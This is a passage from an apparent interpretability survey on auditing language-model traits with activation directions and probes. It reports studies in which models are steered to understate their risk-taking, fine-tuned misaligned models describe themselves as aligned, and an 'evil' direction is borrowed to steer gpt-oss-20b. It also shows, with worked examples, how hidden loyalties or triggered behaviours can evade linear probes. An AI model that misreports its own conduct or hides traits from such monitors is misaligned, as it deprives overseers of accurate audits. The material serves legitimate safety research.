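The nine methods differ mainly in where their contrast comes from. Two use instructions to take or avoid risk in the task. Two compare activations, without such instructions, on card boards or balloons where the model itself chose high or low numbers. Three use descriptions of risk-taking people, and two use Big Five personality profiles. Kocielnik and colleagues steered each model with each direction and compared the effect with those of eight random directions. They counted an effect only if it went the intended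 way and exceeded 3.5 standard deviations of the random effects. The medians below are also in standard deviations of the random effects.

| Source of the direction | Behaviour tests passed | Median effect on behaviour | Median effect on self-report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task instructions | 11 of 16 | 6.2 | 6.9 (Big Five), 33.4 (DOSPERT) |
| The model's own choices | 16 of 16 | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Descriptions of risk-takers | 0 of 24 | 0.7 | 6.6 |
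| Big Five profiles | 0 of 16 | 0.4 | 8.9 |

The directions that five methods produced from descriptions and profiles passed 31 of 40 self-report tests in total and none of the 40 behaviour tests. One of the five methods is the standard persona-vector recipe. For the other four, varying the steering strength over a sixteenfold range did not raise the average effect on behaviour above the random band. Weak steering alone does not explain the lack of effect on behaviour, because when Kocielnik and colleagues gave the models the same descriptions as system prompts, which changed the outputs far more, most of the change was still in self-report.

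These experiments only test steering, so a reading along a description-based direction might still predict which gambles the model takes. Nobody has shown that it does. A researcher could check by taking the reading while the model decides and comparing it with the model's choice.

### Quantity cues and favourable boards

Task instructions seemed to be the exception, since they changed both self-report and behaviour. But one tells the model to "flip as many cards as possible", which asks for a large number as well as for risk. Kocielnik and colleagues built twelve directions for such surface cues. One contrasts "Always turn over many cards" with "few cards" and does not mention risk, yet it shifted behaviour on the card task more than the risk instruction did (2.9 against 1.9 in log-odds). After they removed all twelve cues from the steering vectors, the task instructions kept only 32% of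 their effect on behaviour (95% interval 18 to 47%). The remaining effect did not exceed the random band at any strength.

The directions built from the model's own choices kept 74%, so they depend much less on these cues, but they may have a different confound. Kocielnik and colleagues ranked the boards by how many cards the model expected to turn over, and a sensible player turns over more cards when there are few loss cards. The direction may therefore represent how favourable the board is instead of an appetite for risk. This explanation fits the poor transfer between gambling tasks, where a direction built from one task kept only 7% of its effect on the other. A better contrast would compare bold and cautious choices on the same board.

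### Setting reported and enacted risk against each other

Kocielnik and colleagues then combined a direction *b* that moves behaviour with a direction *s* that moves self-report:

$$v = (1-\beta)\,b \pm \beta\,s$$

They rescaled *v* to length one and varied β from 0.3 to 0.7. A made-up example without the weights shows what the sign does. If *b* raised enacted risk by 40 and reported risk by 2, and *s* raised reported risk by 8 without changing behaviour, then *b* + *s* and *b* − *s* would both raise enacted risk by 40. But *b* + *s* would raise reported risk by 10, while *b* − *s* would lower it by 6, so with *b* − *s* the model would gamble more while describing itself as more careful.

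With the plus sign, reported and enacted risk moved together in 91% of cases. With the minus sign, they moved in opposite directions in 77% of cases (69 to 89% depending on the model). These figures exclude combinations in which *s* had failed to move the questionnaire answers. It was about as easy to make a model understate its risk-taking as overstate it, and understating is the more dangerous error in an audit. Reported and enacted risk were harder to move in opposite directions where *b* alone already moved both the same way.

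These results show that a model can be in a state where its self-description and conduct disagree, but they don't show that training produces such states. Training may even make the two agree. Kocielnik and colleagues cite earlier work in which models fine-tuned on risky choices came to describe themselves as risk-seeking.

These results also don't fully support a separation claim. The steering effects reported earlier survived almost completely when Kocielnik and colleagues removed components from the steering vectors. But when they instead removed the own-choice directions from the model's activations as it ran, the task instructions kept only 29% of their effect on self-report. They don't explain this dependence, which could come from a shared representation of risk or from shared machinery for answering with a number.

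The study's main limit is that it covers only risk-taking, which may be an extreme case. Kocielnik and colleagues chose this trait because earlier work had repeatedly failed to link self-reported risk-taking to behaviour. Risk questionnaires also correlate weakly with risk tasks in people. The models are small, and each test is a single decision, not a long agentic task. The balloon results are less reliable than the card results because the models put only about 4% of their probability on valid numerical answers.

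### Misaligned models that call themselves aligned

A similar gap appears in larger models and for harmful behaviour. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six narrow sets of bad examples. They asked each model 350 questions, ten times each, and counted the questions that drew at least one clearly harmful answer. They also showed each model descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI and asked which it resembled.

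| Fine-tuning data | Questions with a harmful answer | Chose the misaligned description |
|---|---|---|
| Financial, sports and medical advice | 87–93% | 96–100% |
| Insecure code | 65% | 0% |
| Security advice | 97% | 0% |
| Legal advice | 92% | 0% |

Llama 3.1 70B showed the same division less sharply. By contrast, *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) found that models described themselves as more harmful after misaligning training and less harmful after corrective training. The two findings are compatible because, on a scale from 0 to 1, even the models that always chose the aligned description rated themselves at 0.28 to 0.41 for misalignment, compared with 0.04 before fine-tuning. Self-reports can therefore shift in the right direction and still lead to the wrong conclusion. They are also less useful after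 identity training, which trains the self-report directly.

Weckauff and colleagues also trained linear probes for harmful behaviour and for self-assessment, and found the two directions nearly perpendicular in every model. They suggest that the models encode the two independently, which would explain how a model's self-assessment can differ from its behaviour. But the directions were just as perpendicular in the models whose self-descriptions matched their behaviour, so we can't use the angle to predict which models will misdescribe themselves.

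### When the model will not supply the examples

A model may also refuse to write the examples needed for a trait direction. Zeng and colleagues ran into this problem in an audit of 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. The traits covered a therapist's manner, general personality, teaching children, and agentic work. A judge model scored each trait from 0 to 100, first without steering and then at increasing steering strengths. The gain is the rise in score from no steering to the highest strength, averaged over layers.

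| Label | Score without steering | Gain from steering | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 70 or more | 10 or less | 24 | 29 |
| Steerable | Below 70 | 10 or more | 28 | 18 |
| Intractable | Below 70 | 10 or less, or no usable direction | 1 | 5, plus "evil" |

Moving the score threshold by 5 points changed no labels, but moving the gain threshold by 5 changed up to ten labels per model, so borderline labels mean little. The label "intractable" also covers two different situations. In one, researchers have a direction but steering along it has little effect, which is at least weak evidence about the model. If they have no direction at all, the label shows only that the method failed.

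When gpt-oss-20b was tested for "evil", its refusals left the contrast set with no examples of the trait, so Zeng and colleagues used Amoral-GPT-OSS, a public fine-tuned version of the same model that puts completing the task above honesty and consent. Its answers averaged 56 for evil under the evil instruction and 4 under the opposite one. They extracted a direction from these answers and added it to the original gpt-oss-20b, whose evil score then reached 61.6 at the best layer and strength.

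The standard deviation at that setting was 44.4. On a scale of 0 to 100, the largest possible standard deviation for a mean of 61.6 is about 48.6, reached only if every score is 0 or 100. The steered model therefore mostly gave either very evil answers or harmless ones, rather than moderately evil ones. Zeng and colleagues found that the remaining refusals began in the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, where it identified that it was heading towards harmful content and changed course.

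This is good evidence that the original model can still produce evil text, and that its refusal to write examples therefore does not support a claim that the trait is absent. It is weaker evidence about the direction itself, because Zeng and colleagues did not test random directions of the same length, reported the best of many settings, and had gpt-oss-20b judge its own answers. They also used the borrowed direction only for steering, so whether it would measure how evil the original model is at a given moment remains untested.

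### What identity training does to the materials

Identity training changes both how a model describes itself and which examples it will write. In the open recipe from Maiya and colleagues, the model trains on thousands of its own reflections about its character. If malice follows the same pattern as risk-taking in the experiments above, a malice direction built from descriptions would mostly track how the model describes itself. The reading could then fall because the model has learned to call itself kind, even if the model's conduct stayed the same.

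Maiya and colleagues avoid part of this problem in their own evaluation. They give the model two traits from a list of 144 and tell it to adopt one for the conversation without saying which it chose. This tests how the model speaks instead of what it says about itself. But the prompt still names the traits, and choosing how to speak differs from choosing what to do in an agentic task.

A complete refusal to write examples is at least easy to notice. A partial one is more misleading, because the pipeline still returns a direction. Suppose the trait shifts the activation by a vector of length 1, and that single answers scatter randomly around their mean by a distance of 2, at right angles to the trait. An average over *n* answers is then off by about 2/√*n*. With 100 usable answers before training, the error is 0.2. With four after training, it is 1. Ignoring errors in the other mean, the cosine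 between the two extracted directions would be

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + 0.2^2}\,\sqrt{1 + 1^2}} \approx 0.69,$$

although the trait itself has not changed. A researcher could mistake this for a sign that training had reorganised the trait.

Fewer examples do not always weaken a direction this much. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that directions from checkpoints where few answers passed the filter could steer as strongly as directions from later checkpoints. They also found that the "evil" effect rose after the first stage of assistant training, which they attributed to the direction being easier to extract rather than to the model being more evil. So a change in how readily the model writes examples can look like a change in the trait.

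Selection is a harder problem than noise. The answers that a well-trained model still writes may be the mildest ones or the most obviously fictional, and collecting more of them would reduce the noise but not this bias. Researchers who extract a direction after training should therefore report how many answers passed the filter, how strongly those answers showed the trait and how many requests the model refused. They could also cut the examples collected before training down to the same number and range of scores before comparing directions.

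### Borrowing a direction from another model

The most natural model to borrow a direction from is the same model before identity training, when it may still have written malicious examples. This keeps the contrast set fixed but assumes that the trait's direction stays the same after training, and the evidence for that is mixed. Moskvoretskii and colleagues' early directions still steered the finished OLMo-3 assistant. In Apertus-8B, however, "evil" directions from before about 13 trillion training tokens had almost no effect on the finished assistant, while those for impoliteness and sycophancy mostly still worked. Training could have suppressed evil in the assistant or moved it to a new direction, and a low reading along the borrowed direction would not distinguish the two.

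Using a fine-tuned relative such as Amoral-GPT-OSS requires the further assumption that its training did not change what its evil answers have in common. Those answers may also share a habit of finishing the task regardless of the consequences, in which case the direction would measure that habit as well as malice.

A trait direction can also be borrowed from unrelated models. *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations* (2026) describes a method that extracts the direction in several source models, expresses each by its relation to a common set of anchor texts, and averages the results. It then rebuilds the direction in a new model using only that model's activations on the anchors, so the new model never has to write an example of the trait. The method assumes that the anchors cover whatever distinguishes the trait. If they are all ordinary text, malice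 may vary so little among them that the rebuilt direction mostly captures tone or topic.

Borrowing for measurement also calls for a different calculation from borrowing for steering. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* uses linear maps that translate activations between models A and B. To steer B with a vector $v$ from A, one translates the vector into B's space:

$$v_B = M_{A \to B}\,v$$

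To read B with a probe $w$ from A, one instead translates B's activation into A's space and applies the probe there, which is the same as using the direction

$$w_B = M_{B \to A}^{\top}\,w$$

in B. These two operations generally give different directions even when $v$ and $w$ are equal. They coincide if the two models use the same coordinates, which is what Zeng and colleagues assumed, reasonably enough for a fine-tuned relative, when they copied the vector across unchanged. Between model families, successful steering doesn't show that the same translated vector gives a good reading.

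Controls can rule out some bad directions. *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026) compares each steering effect with the effects of a random direction, a perpendicular direction, and a direction from the wrong layer or source model. It accepts the effect as specific only if every control produces less than half of it. An equivalent test for a reading would check whether the borrowed direction separates known cases of the trait in the model under study, but the model refuses to supply those cases.

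Researchers can partly get around this by having the trained model process malicious answers that another model wrote. If the reading doesn't rise, the direction has failed. A rise shows only that the direction registers malicious text, which the model could recognise without being malicious. Researchers can also borrow directions for traits that both models will express, such as sarcasm or anger, and compare them with directions extracted directly from the trained model. Good agreement would make a borrowed malice direction more credible, but the Apertus results show that evil can behave differently from similar traits.

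Researchers can also subtract one model's activations from another's, without using examples of a trait. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) does this with a fine-tuned model and its original on identical prompts. The method doesn't assume that the resulting difference is harmful, so researchers have to steer with it to find out what it does. Comparing a model before and after identity training in this way would show what the training changed on the prompts used. It would not separate malice from changes in tone, and it would miss any trait that the training did not change.

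### Building directions from what the model does

A reading built from the model's observed choices doesn't depend on how the model describes itself or whether it will play a dishonest character. Researchers would collect tasks in which the model sometimes deceives or cheats without being told to, and subtract its activations on the honest runs from those on the dishonest ones. In the risk-taking experiments, only directions derived from observed choices changed behaviour in every test.

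The method works only if the misconduct occurs. If a model behaves well on every available test, there are again no examples of misconduct for the contrast set, and their absence doesn't show whether the model is honest or only careful when tested. The method also assumes that the runs differ in the model's conduct and not in the situation. If a model cheats mainly on hard tasks, the direction may measure difficulty instead of cheating. Repeating the same task many times and comparing the runs with and without cheating would remove that confound.

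The labels also need checking. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* includes an experiment that looks for a direction separating questions a model can answer correctly from those it can't. Abstentions made up 68 to 92% of the second group, so the direction mainly separated declining from answering correctly. After identity training, a set labelled "did not cheat" could also consist largely of refusals, and the direction would then measure willingness to attempt the task.

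The 7% transfer between two gambling tasks suggests that researchers would need a separate direction for each kind of misconduct. Poor transfer between cheating on code and deceiving a user, for example, wouldn't show that the two have separate causes, because each direction may mostly contain features of its own task. Good transfer would be more informative, as long as the tasks share no obvious cue.

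The two remedies can partly make up for each other's weaknesses. Researchers could record misconduct in the model before identity training, when it is more common, and build directions from matched runs of the same tasks. They could then test whether readings along those directions predict the trained model's few remaining lapses. If they do, the directions still work, and a low reading on other runs of those tasks is some evidence of good conduct. If there are no lapses to predict, trusting a low reading requires assuming, without a test, that training left the direction in place.

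## What is missed when a trait is not one direction at one layer?

Better contrast sets, refitted probes and borrowed examples all produce one direction at one layer. A trait may instead vary along several dimensions, follow a curve, appear only when two conditions combine, or build up over many layers. A researcher can then follow the extraction method correctly and still get a reading that misses some or all of the trait.

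### Traits that span several dimensions

Suppose malice has two components, with cruelty on the first entry of the activation and vindictiveness on the second. If the malicious answers in the contrast set contain equal amounts of both, the trait direction is (0.71, 0.71). The states (1, 1) and (2, 0) then both have a reading of 1.41, so training that doubled the model's cruelty and removed its vindictiveness would leave the reading unchanged.

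*Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) suggests that this happens with the "Big Five" personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). It points out that each trait combines quite different questionnaire items, so a vector averaged over items and characters describes an average personality. This may be one reason the paper's vectors detected traits better than they controlled them.

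Ablation has the same weakness. Removing the malice direction from (2, 0) leaves (1, −1), which still contains half the cruelty. The subtitle of *Refit the Probe* (2026) makes the general point that ablating a single direction does not test whether a model needs a feature. A researcher should train a new probe after the ablation to see whether the trait can still be read from what remains.

Cruelty and vindictiveness could be measured separately, but Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, asked whether language models have features that can't be split into separate parts. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into parts that are statistically independent or never occur together, and irreducible otherwise. They searched for irreducible features with sparse autoencoders, networks trained to reconstruct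 each activation as a sum of a few directions from a long list. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, they found the days of the week and the months of the year arranged in order around circles.

They then tested whether models use these circles by asking them questions such as "What day is two days from Monday?" Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. When they moved the representation of the starting day to another day's place on the circle and replaced everything else in the activation with its average, the answer changed to match the new day. In early layers, this worked almost as well as replacing the whole activation.

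A single direction can't read a circular feature such as the day of the week. If the direction points at Monday, Monday has a reading of 1, while Tuesday and Sunday both have a reading of 0.62 because they are equally far from Monday around the circle. Two directions are enough because the circle lies in a plane, so Engels and colleagues still call the feature linear in a broader sense. They found few other clear examples and were unsure whether few exist or their method had missed some. None of their examples was a character trait, although some accounts of emergent misalignment also involve several dimensions.

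### Steering one personality trait moves the others

In *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, the directions for extraversion and openness have a cosine of 0.682. In *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026) tested whether removing such overlap makes traits independent in Llama-3-8B and Ministral-8B. They made the five trait directions perpendicular to one another, steered the models up and down along each one, and interviewed them with questions from a Big Five inventory. GPT-4o-mini scored the answers from 1 to 5.

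The table gives the difference in score between steering up and steering down for Llama-3-8B. The largest possible difference is 4.

| Trait steered | Change in that trait, original directions | Largest change in another trait | Change in that trait, perpendicular directions | Largest change in another trait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.1 | −3.5 (neuroticism) | 2.9 | −3.0 (neuroticism) |
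| Conscientiousness | 2.9 | −2.9 (neuroticism) | 2.9 | 2.6 (agreeableness) |
| Extraversion | 3.0 | −3.1 (neuroticism) | 3.0 | −2.5 (neuroticism) |
| Agreeableness | 3.3 | 2.8 (conscientiousness) | 3.7 | −3.1 (neuroticism) |
| Neuroticism | 3.1 | −3.1 (agreeableness) | 3.2 | −3.1 (agreeableness) |

Making the directions perpendicular barely reduced the side effects. The largest side effect fell on average from 3.1 to 2.9 in Llama and from 2.6 to 2.2 in Ministral, and the text became less fluent.

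Geometry could explain this. The directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, but both have a cosine of 0.71 with (1, 1). If the model represents general pleasantness along (1, 1), steering along either direction makes its answers more pleasant. Bhandari and colleagues favour this kind of explanation. They found that steering towards openness also raised agreeableness, conscientiousness and extraversion and lowered neuroticism, which they describe as movement along a broader social axis. But later layers may also mix traits that were separate at the steered layer, or the judge may give pleasant answers favourable scores on every trait. A researcher could test the judge by having it score passages by people who are imaginative but rude, and checking whether it rates the passages as agreeable.

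Other methods have had more success with several traits at once. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) applies orthogonalised directions in sequence, and reports steering Mistral-7B towards high extraversion, high neuroticism and low agreeableness together. In *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026), a related method reduced but did not eliminate the effect that steering one trait, power, had on another, coordination. The results of one version depended on the order in which the traits were steered. The second trait was easy to control, but steering it strongly affected the first.

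Perpendicular directions are therefore not enough to show that two traits are separate, because steering along them can still change the same behaviour. The results also provide a baseline for claims that traits are linked. If steering towards malice makes a model more deceitful, the effect should be larger than the side effects that steering one ordinary personality trait has on others before anyone attributes it to a shared misaligned cause.

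### Traits on a curved surface

Suppose that as a trait grows stronger, the activation moves around a half circle, from (1, 0) when the trait is absent, through (0, 1) when it is moderate, to (−1, 0) when it is extreme. A contrast set of absent and moderate examples gives the direction (−0.71, 0.71). The reading along this direction is −0.71 for the absent state and 0.71 for both the moderate and extreme states, so it can't distinguish moderate from extreme. A contrast set of moderate and extreme examples gives the direction (−0.71, −0.71), which is perpendicular to the first, and a researcher could easily mistake the two for separate traits. Comparing absent with extreme examples would put all three states in the right order, so it matters how much of the trait's range the contrast set covers.

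Language models represent some quantities along curves. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) describes a model that tracks the number of characters in a line of text along a curve through several dimensions. Many attention heads each contribute part of the curvature. In *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), the best probe direction rotated as the mean of a distribution changed, so a probe needed at least two dimensions to follow it.

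In *PersonaManifold*, Xu, Xu and Wu (2026) looked for curvature among personas. They had three models of seven to eight billion parameters answer 40 questions as each of about 2,000 personas, including professionals and literary characters. For each persona, they averaged the activations over the answers and subtracted the model's neutral state, which gave one point. They estimate that these points vary along 15 to 23 dimensions.

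They then tested which measure of distance best predicts similar behaviour. For each of 10,000 sets of three personas, they checked whether one persona's point was closer to the point of the persona that behaved similarly than to the point of the one that behaved differently. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Distance | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 62.1% | 61.5% | 60.8% |
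| Straight line, giving more weight to rare kinds of variation | 64.3% | 63.9% | 63.0% |
| Shortest path through neighbouring personas | 65.8% | 65.1% | 64.3% |
| Shortest path, with that weighting applied locally | 68.2% | 67.0% | 65.9% |

The last measure improved on the straight line by 11 to 12 percentage points for the quarter of pairs whose path deviated most from that line, but by only 1 to 1.5 points for the quarter whose path nearly matched it.

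Straight lines evidently miss some of the structure among personas, but that structure may not be a smooth curve. If the personas form separate clusters, a path through neighbours would also have to go around the empty space between them. Xu and colleagues checked that their curvature estimates were not just a result of how densely the personas were sampled, but this doesn't show that the regions between personas correspond to anything meaningful in the model. The results also concern whole personas, each reduced to one average, so a single trait such as malice could still vary along a nearly straight line.

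The weekday circle shows why the gaps matter. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) moved activations around the circle in equal steps in an early layer of Llama-3.1-8B. The model's output changed little near each day and quickly in between, as if the circle were seven separate states. The circle also seems not to be a continuous scale of time, although Engels and colleagues had found that "very early" on a day shifted its representation towards the previous day. Gupta and colleagues found that 99.8% of the variation with clock time lay outside the plane of the circle. Time of day moved a point around the circle by at most 6.3 degrees, about as much as phrases such as "very rainy" did, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Moving an activation along the circle barely changed the hour the model predicted.

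If kind and malicious personas are separate states, a reading halfway between them may come from a state the model never enters by itself, or it may be an average over answers from both personas. In either case, it doesn't mean that the model is half as malicious as the malicious persona.

### Curves from linear features, and short distances

Curved structure can also arise from linear features that occur together. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue that language models build representations from a stable set of basic directions. They predict that sparse autoencoders of different sizes will find many of the same directions. In one of the two embedding models they tested, 72.6% of the directions found by an autoencoder with 4,096 features had matches in all five larger autoencoders.

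One experiment meant to show that this theory can accommodate curves used all 366 dates in a leap year and kept only how strongly each date activated twelve month-related features. It discarded the directions of those features, so any shape in the result had to come from which features were active together. The dates still formed a curve like the one in the full representations, and colours did the same with eight features. Such a curve could arise if, for example, a date in late January also weakly activates the feature for February.

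Peng and colleagues used text-embedding models instead of models that write answers, and chose the features by inspection. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) also finds that recovering curves from groups of features is possible but unreliable, partly because one feature can respond to several concepts. So the results for dates and colours show that a curve is compatible with linear features, but not that every curve comes from them. Even if every curve did come from them, a single trait direction would miss much of the structure, because rebuilding the circle of dates took twelve features.

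Ma, Zhang and Weng (2026), in *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models*, defend straight directions differently. They assume that a trait score is approximately linear near typical activations:

$$g(h + \delta) = g(h) + a\,(\delta \cdot d) + \varepsilon, \qquad |\varepsilon| \le L\lVert\delta\rVert^2$$

Here $g$ is the score, $δ$ is a small change to the activation $h$, $d$ is the trait direction, and $a$ and $L$ are constants. Any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough distance, but doubling the size of the change quadruples the possible error.

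The method averages the model's activations under a neutral prompt and under two opposite prompts, then finds where the neutral average lies on the line between the other two. A judge scores the answers given under the two opposite prompts, and the neutral state is assigned the same relative position between those scores. If the neutral average lies 40% of the way along the line and the judge's scores are 10 and 90, the neutral score is 42. These scores were very stable. Over ten rewordings, the neuroticism score of Qwen-2.5-7B had a standard deviation of 0.83, compared with 2.88 when the judge scored open-ended answers directly and 18.1 on a short questionnaire.

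Stable scores are not evidence of linearity, though, since a method that always returned 50 would also be stable. For Llama-3-8B, the method put neuroticism at 32, while the judge's scores for the model's answers averaged 12. We would expect such a gap if the neutral state lay well off the line or the score did not rise evenly along it, although the judge's scores could also be wrong. The line runs between two opposite instructions, which may be too far apart for the assumption of linearity to hold. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the method can fail when a trait's effects are curved, form several clusters or depend strongly on context. Their assumption is more plausible for comparing two similar checkpoints of a model than for comparing a model before and after heavy identity training.

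### Traits that need two conditions

A linear reading can miss a trait completely when the trait depends on a combination of features. Suppose a model secretly favours one company, so it argues for low prices when the company is buying and high prices when it is selling. Let the first entry of the activation be +1 if the company is buying and −1 if it is selling, and let the second be +1 if the model argues for a low price and −1 if it argues for a high one.

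| Company | Model argues for | Activation | Product of the entries | Favours the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buying | Low price | (1, 1) | 1 | Yes |
| Selling | High price | (−1, −1) | 1 | Yes |
| Buying | High price | (1, −1) | −1 | No |
| Selling | Low price | (−1, 1) | −1 | No |

The two activations with favouritism average to (0, 0), and so do the two without it, so the mean-difference direction is zero. With real data, chance variation would leave a small difference, and scaling it to length one would turn it into a direction that looks normal but is meaningless.

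Even with the best weights and threshold, a linear rule gets only three of the four cases right. For example, "the entries add up to more than 1" identifies favouritism when the company is buying but misses it when the company is selling. The product of the two entries classifies all four cases correctly.

Dishonesty could take this form too, because a lie is a mismatch between what the model believes and what it asserts. Neither saying "yes" nor believing that the answer is "no" is a sign of lying on its own.

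A misaligned trait that appears only in certain contexts will have this structure if the context changes what counts as misbehaviour. Training that looks only at averages could also fail to remove it. If the company buys and sells equally often, the biased model argues for low prices half the time, just as an unbiased model might. Splitting the data by context would reveal the bias but could mislead a researcher about its cause. The trait direction is (0, 1) in the buying cases and (0, −1) in the selling cases. The cosine between them is −1, so the researcher might report two opposed traits when the model has only one loyalty.

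Many triggered behaviours are easier to detect because they require two conditions at once, such as a trigger and an opportunity to do harm. If each condition is coded as 1 when present and −1 when absent, only (1, 1) counts as the trait. The mean is (1, 1) with the trait and (−1/3, −1/3) without it, and the readings are 1.41 when both conditions hold, 0 when one does and −1.41 when neither does. A threshold between 0 and 1.41 separates the cases. But the direction only combines the two conditions, each of which may be harmless, so an unusually strong trigger with no opportunity, say (3, −1), also has a reading of 1.41. And if the contrast set never contains the trigger, it contains no examples of the trait.

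A model might also compute the product and store the result along a new direction, where a linear reading would work. In *Refit the Probe*, small models learned to do this for parity, the task of telling whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of ones. Parity is the same kind of problem as the table above, but with more than two entries multiplied together. Probes recovered it with at least 99.97% accuracy, compared with about 50% for probes trained on shuffled labels. Whether a larger model does this would depend on whether later layers use the result. A model that plans to help the company probably represents that plan somewhere, but one that has only learned separate habits for buying and selling might have no such representation.

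### What a flexible probe can learn by itself

A nonlinear probe, such as a small neural network, can detect these traits because it can follow curves and compute products. But it can also learn the task itself instead of reading the answer from the model. In the pricing example, a probe that can multiply would detect favouritism from the two entries even if no part of the model ever combined them. The probe would be right about the model's behaviour, but this would not show that the model represents favouritism, let alone uses that representation.

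*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. The main task was to predict each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. The control task gave every word in the vocabulary a random label from the same 45 categories, so a word such as "run" kept its label wherever it appeared. Because these labels have nothing to do with grammar, a probe can succeed only by memorising each word's label. Selectivity is the accuracy on the main task minus the accuracy on the control task.

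| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The two large probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the neural network can memorise nearly any labelling, so its accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Shrinking the network to ten hidden units raised selectivity and barely reduced its accuracy. Dropout, the usual method for restraining such probes, did not reliably help.

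The same check still catches errors in current models. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) trained nonlinear probes on six models. For the colours of objects, the correct answer was among the probe's top ten guesses 82 to 88% of the time, but the figure was 88 to 99% on randomly shuffled labels, so the first result is not evidence that the probe had found colour information in the model. Other tasks passed the check easily. In five of the 72 combinations of model and task, the nonlinear probe was the only decoder that succeeded. Information that only a nonlinear probe can read therefore seems to be real but uncommon, at least for tasks such as naming capital cities and first letters.

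A control task can be a poor match for the real one, though. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that predicting fixed random labels is rather trivial and unlike language, since the best strategy is to memorise them. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) found negative selectivity on two tasks about sentence structure. The control labels depended on word identity, which is easy to read from the activations, while the true labels depended more on context. Low or negative selectivity therefore doesn't show that the information is absent.

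A control for a trait probe should match the shortcut the probe is most likely to use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for probes that predict which states from a model's written reasoning will help the model answer correctly when inserted into another run. Earlier states help more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat the shuffled control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

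A malice probe might learn to recognise particular personas or prompts instead of malice. Researchers could give each persona a random label and measure how well the probe learns those labels. They could also shuffle the malice labels within each persona to test whether the probe distinguishes malicious from harmless answers by the same persona. An even simpler precaution is to test the probe on personas left out of training.

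Even when a probe has high selectivity, only an intervention can show that the model uses what the probe reads. Intervening is harder with a nonlinear probe because there is no single direction to add or remove. Engels and colleagues could intervene on weekdays because they knew the feature was a circle and could move a point to another place on it, but nobody knows the shape of malice as clearly.

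### Reading across layers

A reading at one layer can also miss a trait because the model has not computed it yet. In *Sky sphere representation in language models*, Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026) asked seven models of 32 to 235 billion parameters what lies near various stars and constellations, and tried to predict each object's position from the activations. In most of the models, the positions formed a sphere. The signal was weak and scattered over many dimensions in early layers, but deeper in the model it became one of the main sources of variation in the activations. At best, it accounted for 65 to 85% of the variance in the positions of objects left out of the fit. It nearly vanished from the main dimensions when the prompts were about other things, such as an object's temperature or discovery.

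Activations from gpt-oss-120b, one of the seven models, predicted the objects' coordinates poorly at every depth, but the model placed more than 70% of the objects within one degree when asked directly. It would therefore have been wrong to conclude from the activations that the model couldn't locate the objects. The model could reason before answering, but not before its activations were recorded, so the positions may form only during the reasoning. A model could likewise form a deceptive plan while reasoning, even if no layer contains that plan when the model first reads the prompt.

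Information also moves between tokens. In the weekday experiments, the models copied the starting day to the last token of the question around layers 15 to 17. In later layers, changing the activation at the day's token had little effect on the answer. A researcher who looked only at that token there might conclude that the model did not use the circle.

The remedy is to extract and test a direction at every layer, which is called a layer sweep. In *PersonaManifold*, path distances predicted behaviour on Llama with 63.1% accuracy in shallow layers, 68.2% in middle layers and 65.8% in deep layers. The best layer varies between models. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), a probe that detects answers from models instructed to deceive was most accurate around layer 14 in Llama 3.1 8B and layer 21 in Gemma 2 9B.

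The layer with the highest accuracy need not be the most informative one. On ELMo, a linear probe for parts of speech was slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer had the advantage because word identity is easier to read there. Accuracy also doesn't show where the model uses the information. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) trained probes on Chameleon-7B, a model of text and images, to tell navigation problems from logic problems. The probes identified a wide region, from layer 0 to layer 15, but changing the activations at a single layer had the largest effect at layer 5. So a sweep across layers should include steering or ablation as well as readings.

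Combining readings from several layers can reveal a trait that is faint in each one. Suppose the average readings with and without a trait differ by half a standard deviation at each of 16 layers. If the random variation at each layer were independent, adding the readings would increase the difference to 0.5 × √16, or 2 standard deviations. In practice, the gain will be smaller because the residual stream carries much of the same variation from one layer to the next. If all the variation were shared, there would be no gain.

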